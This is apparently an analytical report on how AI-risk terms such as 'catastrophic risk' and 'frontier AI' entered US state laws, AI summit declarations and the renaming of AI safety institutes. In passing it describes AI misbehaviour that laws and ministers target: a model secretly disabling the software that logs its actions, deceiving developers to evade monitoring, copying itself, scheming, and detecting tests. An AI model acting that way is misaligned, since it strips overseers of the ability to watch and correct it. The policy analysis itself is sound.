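| 250 billion | 34 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 250 billion | 68 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 25 billion | 34 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Computation used in later training also counts toward the threshold. Training a model with 480 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. If the developer then uses another 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping the main training run just below it and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

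A developer's revenue then determines its duties. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue trains the 500-billion-parameter model. California requires it to publish a short report on the model, tell the state about serious incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing such risks, because that duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Under the June draft in Congress, the start-up would have had no duties as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as one, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan applies the term to "any entity" in interstate or foreign commerce that trains such a model.

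### From "existential" to "catastrophic"

The laws in California, New York and Illinois also replace Bostrom's "existential risk" with "catastrophic risk". All three define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute significantly to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, in a single incident.

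The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law puts human extinction in the same category as an accident that injures 51 people, which a bad train crash can do and from which a city recovers within weeks. Bostrom had defined "existential risk" to separate the two. If one treats "catastrophic" as the successor to "existential", this is vertical creep in Haslam's sense. It is not dilution, because a court could apply the new term more easily than the old one.

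These laws leave out the second half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. If a world government used AI to end all political freedom for ever, that would not be a catastrophe under these laws unless it also killed people or destroyed property. Nor would a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, because the harm has to come from a single incident. The June draft in Congress left out the "single incident" condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so it could have counted deaths from many separate events. New York's law also says that a fall in share values is not damage to property, so a stock-market crash would not qualify by itself.

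"Systemic risk", the EU's term, is familiar from banking, where it means the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system. The AI Act uses it for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the European market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount of damage and is much broader than California's. The EU's code of practice for developers, however, narrows it to four dangers, which Maldonado lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

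### What the laws kept and left out

Several of the AI-risk community's oldest worries remain in the state laws despite the change of vocabulary. Loss of control is one of the laws' three routes to catastrophe, and California's legislature also named it in the opening findings of SB 53, alongside hacking and biological attacks. The laws also cover weapons, although governments feared those long before anyone connected them with AI.

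The clause on deception is the most distinctive. All three state laws require developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They must report it even if nobody was hurt. If a model being used inside the company secretly disabled the software that records its actions, the developer would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York or Illinois. It would not have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, companies would have a reason to avoid looking for deception.

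The laws also cover unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *AI 2027* had described such a danger, in which a company automates its research in secret.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025 went further in adopting the community's vocabulary. It listed "scheming behavior" among the dangers it covered, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Safety researchers use "scheming" to mean an AI hiding its real aims from the people overseeing it. The Great American AI Act, by contrast, dropped the deception clause from its definition of a reportable incident, although the definition did not require anyone to have been harmed.

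The state laws' definitions do not include the terms "extinction", "superintelligence", "AGI" or "alignment". The laws also omit the compulsory safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, and none of the three states requires a regulator to approve a model before its release. Each large developer decides what level of ability would be dangerous and how it will respond, then publishes those decisions. The state can punish a developer that breaks its own rules, and fines in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

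These laws also don't cover the harms that critics of existential-risk talk wanted legislators to address, such as discrimination and surveillance. Maldonado thinks these harms belong in separate statutes because they depend on how people use a system, not on how a developer builds it, and points to rules in Colorado, Illinois and California that already deal with them.

### How well does the threshold work?

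Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for the current definitions and expects them to cover too many models. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Sexton takes more exact figures from the same research:

| Date | Models above 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Models above 10²⁶ operations (US states) |
|---|---|---|
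| June 2025 | At least 30 | A handful |
| 2030, projected | 357 | 239 |

If the projection is right, two thirds of the models above the European threshold in 2030 will also be above the American one, so the tenfold difference between the thresholds will matter much less than it did in 2025. A category meant for a few exceptional systems would contain hundreds. Fewer companies than models would face the full rules, because one company can release many models and the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

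The threshold can also miss dangerous models, since better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. If improvements halved the number needed, a developer could match the 500-billion-parameter model in the example above with 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and California's law would not apply. California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law.

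Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them. Maldonado raises the same objection about quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, and pruning, which removes some of them. The objection seems weaker there because California counts the original training as well as later changes, so a compressed copy of a covered model arguably remains covered.

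Reasoning models pose a further problem because much of their computing takes place after training, when they work through users' questions at length before answering. The state laws count reinforcement learning but not this later computing, so they could cover one model and not another that is equally capable in use. Sexton adds that the laws apply to models and not to the software that lets them act. An agent such as OpenClaw, which can control a computer, may be risky in ways that its underlying model is not.

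Defenders of the threshold can accept most of these points. The count is still one of the few facts about a model that its developer can know before training it, and Sexton, who eventually wants a better definition, calls it a workable proxy for now. A test of dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but the developer could run it only after training the model, when thieves could already steal it.

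### Who may change the number?

Most of the proposed remedies keep a threshold and make it easier to update. California has chosen the weakest method. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify this. Under the September 2025 bill in Congress, the energy secretary could likewise propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

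According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the Act would let officials adjust its thresholds by regulation. This is faster than passing a law but can still take years. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates from several federal agencies ranging from six months to more than four years per rule. The average was about 18 months at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Small changes can take less time, and Congress can authorise a quicker procedure. Congress would also need to give the agency clear authority, because American courts may reject a regulation of great economic or political importance that Congress has not plainly allowed.

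The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold, and the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Maldonado and Sexton want the United States to go further and base its definition on capabilities. Maldonado proposes that Congress tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write such a definition with advice from companies and update it regularly. This would solve the problem of distilled models, but it would also let the companies that know most about their models' abilities influence which models the law covers.

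The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for parameters or training operations. The term covers models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", as well as agents and robots built on them. It therefore includes specialized systems, which the American laws leave out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked in 2023 where the term "frontier AI" came from, led the report with Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

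The report also uses the word "existential", which American legislators avoided. "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" is one of its five categories of impact, and the definition includes threats to "humanity's long-term survival and development", which is close to Bostrom's idea. But the report describes the conditions that could trigger such risks as poorly understood, and it treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing. It could define "frontier AI" and "existential risks" this loosely because it is a reference work that binds no company or government. A developer with a 250-billion-parameter model could not tell from the report whether its model was frontier AI, but could work this out under California's definition with a single multiplication.

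## The wording of the AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments have issued declarations at four AI summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Unlike the World Internet Conference's report, these declarations have to be signed by governments. They are not legally binding, but every signatory has to accept the wording, so a word usually stays in only if no important participant objects.

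The New Delhi text is still the latest summit declaration. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. There, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss minister announced that the city will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027.

### Titles and signatories

Each host gave its summit a different name, and only the first name included "safety".

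| Summit | Text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, leaders | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Seoul Summit, ministers | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
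| AI Action Summit, Paris | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late, in October 2024. Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and organizations on the New Delhi list when the text came out, and the official list now has 92, including Russia and Iran.

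France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the leaders at Seoul used it, and before Donald Trump won the American election that November. Switzerland is using the neutral name "Geneva AI Summit". The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of the two priorities in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) includes the "safe use of AI".

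### Counting the words

The figures below come from a hand count of four official English copies: the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The count excludes titles, section headings and lists of signatories. It includes words within names ("AI Safety Summit") and compounds ("pro-innovation"), but not related words such as "inclusivity" or "innovative".

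| | Bletchley | Seoul Declaration | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 795 | 890 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "loss of control" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "alignment" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
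| "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The raw counts overstate the early decline of "safety" because the texts differ in length. The word appears about 10.6 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text, 11.8 times in the Seoul Declaration and five times in the Paris statement. Its rate dropped at Paris, where two of the four uses refer to the earlier summits. The rate of "frontier" fell sooner, from seven per thousand words at Bletchley to three in the Seoul Declaration.

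"Innovation" appears three times in each of the later texts, so it did not surge to replace "safety". "Inclusive" is most common in the Bletchley text and missing from the New Delhi one, although the New Delhi text is largely about giving poorer countries access to AI. It uses the phrase "democratizing AI resources" instead. A word count can therefore miss a subject that a text covers at length. The New Delhi text also uses "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 900 words.

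The Seoul column covers only the leaders' text. Their ministers issued a longer statement the next day that uses "frontier" more than ten times, so comparing only the leaders' declarations understates the Seoul summit's concern with dangerous models.

### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The strongest warning in the Bletchley Declaration is that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. The signatories defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced models of the day and included some specialized systems that could cause harm.

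In this sentence, governments conceded a good deal to the AI-risk community by accepting that the harm could be catastrophic and that it could occur without anyone intending it. A declaration about terrorists and hackers alone would not have needed the word "unintentional". Just before this sentence, the signatories named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risks. The same ten words appear in a recital of the EU's AI Act of 2024, so the phrase was probably copied from one text to the other. "Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", because it could mean only that a machine is hard to steer.

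The same sentence leaves much about the harm unspecified. "Potential" gives no probability, and "even" places catastrophe at the far end of a range that starts with serious harm. The signatories did not say who would suffer the harm or whether anyone could recover from it, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on both. Governments could therefore sign with different harms in mind, from a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for a month to human extinction.

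News coverage lost some of this caution. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". This wording describes a risk to humanity from AI in general, not just from the most advanced models, and is much closer to the claim of existential risk than anything the governments signed.

The declaration does not explain why it says "catastrophic" and not "existential", so the reasons have to be inferred. Governments routinely plan for catastrophes such as pandemics, floods and chemical attacks. American and Chinese officials could agree that AI might cause one without agreeing which, or whether a machine could ever take power from people. Using "existential" would have required a view on the future of the species and meant taking sides in a public quarrel, two days after 122 organizations complained to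 Sunak about the summit's priorities. The governments also promised only more research and meetings, which would have looked odd if they had declared humanity's survival at stake.

The difficulty was more likely in getting 28 countries to assert the claim together than in the word "extinction" or the idea itself, which neither side of the negotiation seems to have treated as off-limits. Von der Leyen had read the extinction statement aloud in September, and the EU also signed the Bletchley declaration. Three years later, people from Chinese technology companies contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, which uses the word.

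### What the companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit, "severe" replaced "catastrophic". On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ritchie and colleagues note that these drew on existing safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One signatory, Zhipu AI, was Chinese, although China did not sign either of the governments' texts.

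The commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, turn a general fear into a series of steps. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them
- explain how it would stay below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft
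- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them
- publish a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Tests before release show that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tests it again. The company has promised not to release the model if testers can still get the instructions.

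However, each company chooses its own threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and should take advice from its home government "as appropriate". A less cautious competitor could set its threshold high enough for the same model to pass. The commitments are public promises, with no penalty for breaking them.

People who welcomed the agreement interpreted it differently. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, describes the thresholds as "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had objected to the attention existential risk received at Bletchley, was pleased that Britain and the industry were now concentrating on misinformation, data security and bias. However, the frameworks Cohere had just agreed to publish were supposed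 to focus on severe risks.

The ministers used the strongest language of any of the summits. In their statement, they recognized two sources of severe risk (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A model might help people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to prevent "misuse or misalignment" and planned to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before the Paris summit. The UK Government (2024) presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together.

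### What became of the commitments at Paris

The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not use the words "severe" or "frontier". Its signatories praised the first two summits and added, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic usage, noting something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The leaders at Seoul had also only "noted" the commitments, but they had recognized the "particular responsibility" of companies that develop frontier AI. The Paris signatories left that sentence out. The only risks they mentioned were those "to information integrity", meaning roughly false and misleading content.

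The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought that the emphasis on benefits at Paris put the aims of the commitments in doubt. By its count, 20 organizations had signed up, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. Companies continued to publish safety frameworks after diplomats lost interest in them, and the idea of the threshold moved from summit texts into company policy and state law. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025, and that September California required the largest developers to publish one.

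The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement (Business Standard, 2025). The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. American officials do not seem to have published a formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety.

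Britain complained that the Paris statement did too little about one kind of danger, while Vance wanted less talk of danger altogether, so the two refusals to sign were not both rejections of AI safety. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which addresses Britain's complaint less than the Paris statement did. Its strongest statement on danger is that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important".

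### The report commissioned at Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Unlike the summits, the report has kept "safety" in its name.

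Bengio and colleagues call the technology "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term does not indicate how advanced or dangerous a system is. They use "frontier" mainly to describe where the risks come from, defining their subject as "emerging risks" that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second left these out, partly because a new UN scientific panel was expected to deal with broader concerns. This brought the report closer to the original subject of the Bletchley summit at a time when the summits were moving away from it.

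The 2026 edition has a section of about eight pages on loss of control, placed under "malfunctions" next to a section on unreliable systems. This classification makes loss of control sound like an engineering fault rather than a machine uprising, and separates it from deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

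Other experts have since used more urgent language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". It refers to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". National bodies differ in how much attention they give the subject. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the mandate of South Korea's safety institute includes loss of control, whereas its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity.

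### Did governments reject the concern?

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, says that a consensus about safety gave way at Paris to one about action, opportunity and faster innovation, and that Seoul had foreshadowed this by adding innovation to the agenda. The disappearance of "risk" fits this account well. The claim about Seoul is weaker, because innovation was already in the Bletchley text. MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024) reports that South Korea's president proposed innovation as one of three values, alongside safety and inclusiveness. The next day the ministers issued their warning about models that evade oversight.

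The other reading is that new hosts and new members brought their own priorities. France had planned a broader meeting from early on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists "trust, safety and security" as one of five themes for Paris, alongside public goods, work, culture and global governance. The summit's head, Anne Bouverot, wanted a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and help for developing countries to pay for computing. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next, had leaned the same way since 2023. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a declaration by 29 nations in New Delhi in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, as more favourable to innovation.

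Many of the countries that joined later also had more immediate worries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African governments' strategies and public statements, found that their safety concerns were overwhelmingly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Ethiopia and Senegal, which both endorsed the New Delhi text, concentrated on adopting AI and profiting from it. The UN Secretary-General expressed the same priority in a speech warning of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

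Wider membership cannot fully explain the change in wording, though. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so poorer countries were evidently willing to sign a text that mentioned severe risks and misalignment. The leaders' text from Seoul had far fewer signatories, yet its wording was milder. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk at all. They made up less than a third of its 90 countries but included the richest and most powerful ones.

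The number of signatures is also a poor measure of who influenced the wording. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) objects to the practice of inviting countries in regions such as Africa to sign agreements that others have already drafted. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests a smaller group for advanced AI, with 16 members including China, the United States and India, because other institutions already give poorer countries a place to discuss broader issues. But all 16 endorsed the New Delhi text, so a smaller group would not by itself bring back the old vocabulary.

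A word's absence from the declaration may reveal little about a government's views. Ashwini Vaishnaw, technology minister of India, the summit's host, wrote a foreword to the 2026 safety report, which was published in the same month as the summit. In the foreword, he praised tests of models, "dangerous capability thresholds" and promises to act if a model crosses them, none of which appears in the declaration. The second reading therefore accounts better for the new titles and subjects, while the first may account for the refusal to include even one sentence about severe risks. A single government could have blocked such a sentence, regardless of what the other 89 thought.

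It is unclear who, if anyone, removed the word "safety" from the 2026 declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. The draft is almost identical to the final text and already lacks the word, so any argument over it must have ended before the leaders arrived.

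## Governments drop "AI safety" from names and texts after 2024

Diplomats negotiate summit texts in private, so it is hard to tell who took a word out. Changes to an agency's name are easier to trace, because a minister or official usually announces them and gives a reason. Between February 2025 and May 2026, governments removed "safety" from the names of four official AI bodies, then renamed one of the four again.

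### The new names

| Date | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | To reflect its focus on serious risks "with security implications" |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | To evaluate AI systems and find threats without limiting innovators |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | To keep up with the technology's development |
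| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | To reflect wider goals, including innovation and adoption |
| Late 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | None |

Britain was the first to drop the word, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks he meant. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also argued that the change would help the economy because people who trust AI will use it more.

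The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into a center that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The center would be the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, arrange voluntary tests, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries.

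Nine countries and the EU had founded the international network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". A year later its members met in San Diego and agreed on the new name. The UK government announced it on 9 December 2025 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. The announcement attributes the change to "evolving priorities". Nobody mentioned that there was also a practical reason, since two of the network's most prominent members had by then stopped calling themselves safety institutes.

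The fourth change came on 29 May 2026, when NIST announced a new name and scope for its AI consortium. NIST had brought together more than 280 organizations in 2023 to help write guidelines for measuring and testing AI. It said the group would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, published that day by the trade publication FedScoop, treats the change as part of a wider shift under President Trump. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may use only one description of the work in public, which refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and must submit any opinion article to NIST before publication.

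The American center then got its third name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives no date or reason for the new name, but the order is the obvious explanation. The page's list of duties is almost the same as Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI". The consortium has kept "AI" in its name, although NIST now asks applicants for expertise in subjects such as "Super Intelligence Explainability and Interpretability".

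Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes throughout 2025. India announced an AI Safety Institute that January, and Australia announced one in November, nine months after Britain had dropped the name. For more than a year, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation shared the abbreviation CAISI.

### How "safety" became an easy target

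Engineers have a fairly narrow idea of safety. Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, under which a system is safe if it does not create an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Industrial standards for cars and electronic equipment rely on this definition. It makes a car whose brakes fail unsafe, but engineers would not traditionally have used that word for a program that unfairly refuses people loans.

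By 2024 the British government was using "safety" for both kinds of problem. Its AI Safety Institute listed discrimination, biased outputs and influence on democracy among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI systems. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had asked ministers for an "expansive" definition of safety, and its own list of harms included poor working conditions for people who help make AI systems. Over the same period, researchers and AI companies increasingly used "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction. Fearnley and Habli count the extension of "safety" to systemic injustice and extinction as horizontal creep, in Haslam's sense, because both are new kinds of harm. They also find vertical creep, because some researchers now include milder harms, such as a chatbot's effects on users' mood and emotional wellbeing.

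After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli are less critical of this broad meaning. They point to the safety case, a document that originated in Britain's nuclear industry, in which an operator argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can refer to many harms, the operator has to specify which harms it considered and whom it protected. But they also blame the broad meaning for some of the quarrels between researchers who work on different harms.

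Their paper is mainly about researchers and regulators, but it helps explain what politicians did with the word. An opponent of AI safety could attack whichever part of it an audience disliked most. To someone who believed that social-media companies had suppressed conservative opinions, safety meant censorship, because a "safe" chatbot refused to say certain things. To an investor who remembered the pause letter, it meant delay. Either complaint could then discredit everything else called "safety", including tests of whether a model could help someone make nerve gas.

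On the day of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, described part of this problem in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It wrote that for some people "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue".

Vice President JD Vance made both complaints in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also advised the audience to be suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, because the rules might protect them from competitors. Some critics on the left had made much the same argument about the frontier-AI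 debate. Vance said that not all safety concerns should "go out the window", but that governments should now concentrate on opportunity.

That June, Lutnick complained that others had long imposed "censorship and regulations" on innovators "under the guise of national security". The complaint was odd because national security was the one reason for testing AI that his new center kept. He then said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" and that the center would keep AI systems secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this "somewhat contradictory" and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Lutnick's complaint would make more sense with "safety" in place of "national security", and he may have meant that, but the department's published statement doesn't confirm this.

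Britain announced the new name three days after Vance's speech. Officials are unlikely to have arranged the whole plan in that time, since it also included a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Home Office, the interior ministry. A wish to please Washington may still be part of the explanation, because the new administration's views were already known, but Kyle gave only domestic reasons.

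### What is the difference between safety and security?

Safety covers accidents and harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. Suppose an AI system controls the chemicals at a water-treatment plant. If it adds too much chlorine because it misread a sensor, that is a safety failure, but if a hacker made it do so, that is a security failure. The water makes people equally ill either way, but the plant needs better testing to prevent the first failure and better defences to prevent the second.

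Loss of control fits partly under "safety" and partly under "security". When an AI system turns off its own monitoring to finish a task, no outside attacker is involved, so the problem seems to be one of safety. But the system is also working against the people in charge of it, as a spy would, and some of the same precautions apply. A government can therefore move the subject from "safety" to "security" without changing what its researchers do.

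Many languages have one everyday word for both "safety" and "security". The Center for AI Policy cites Chinese, which uses *ānquán* for both, including in discussions of AI. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* are similar. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has "Safety" in its English name because a translator had to choose between the two words. The British announcement would have been hard to translate into Chinese, since the old and new names most naturally translate the same way. France's institute, set up in January 2025, is for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI, and *sécurité* can be translated as either English word.

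In English, however, the choice suggested a change of subject. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that every example in the British announcement had a clear perpetrator: someone making a weapon, breaking into a computer, committing fraud or abusing a child. It worried that the institute would neglect systems that fail on their own in electricity grids, financial markets or war. It argued that concentrating only on misuse was like worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring the aircraft's condition.

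Ten days later, Kyle addressed this worry in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) referred to Bengio's safety report and wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government "cannot afford to ignore them". He was now using "security" to include dangers that need no human attacker, which had been part of the meaning of "safety".

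Reporters and campaigners also disagreed about whether the institute's job had grown or shrunk. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) describes a broader role, in which an institute concerned with "more existential risks" would also monitor fraud and child sexual abuse. The Center for AI Policy saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing". Each was partly right, because the institute took on work on crime and dropped its work on bias.

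### Did the work change with the name?

The remits changed in different ways in the two countries:

| Subject | British institute since February 2025 | American center since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other government programmes | Not in its remit |
| Misinformation | Not among its stated priorities | Not in its remit |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Continued | Continued |
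| Loss of control | Continued | Not named in its remit |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added, with a dedicated team | Not in its remit |
| Models from rival countries | Tests models "wherever they come from" | A major part of its work |

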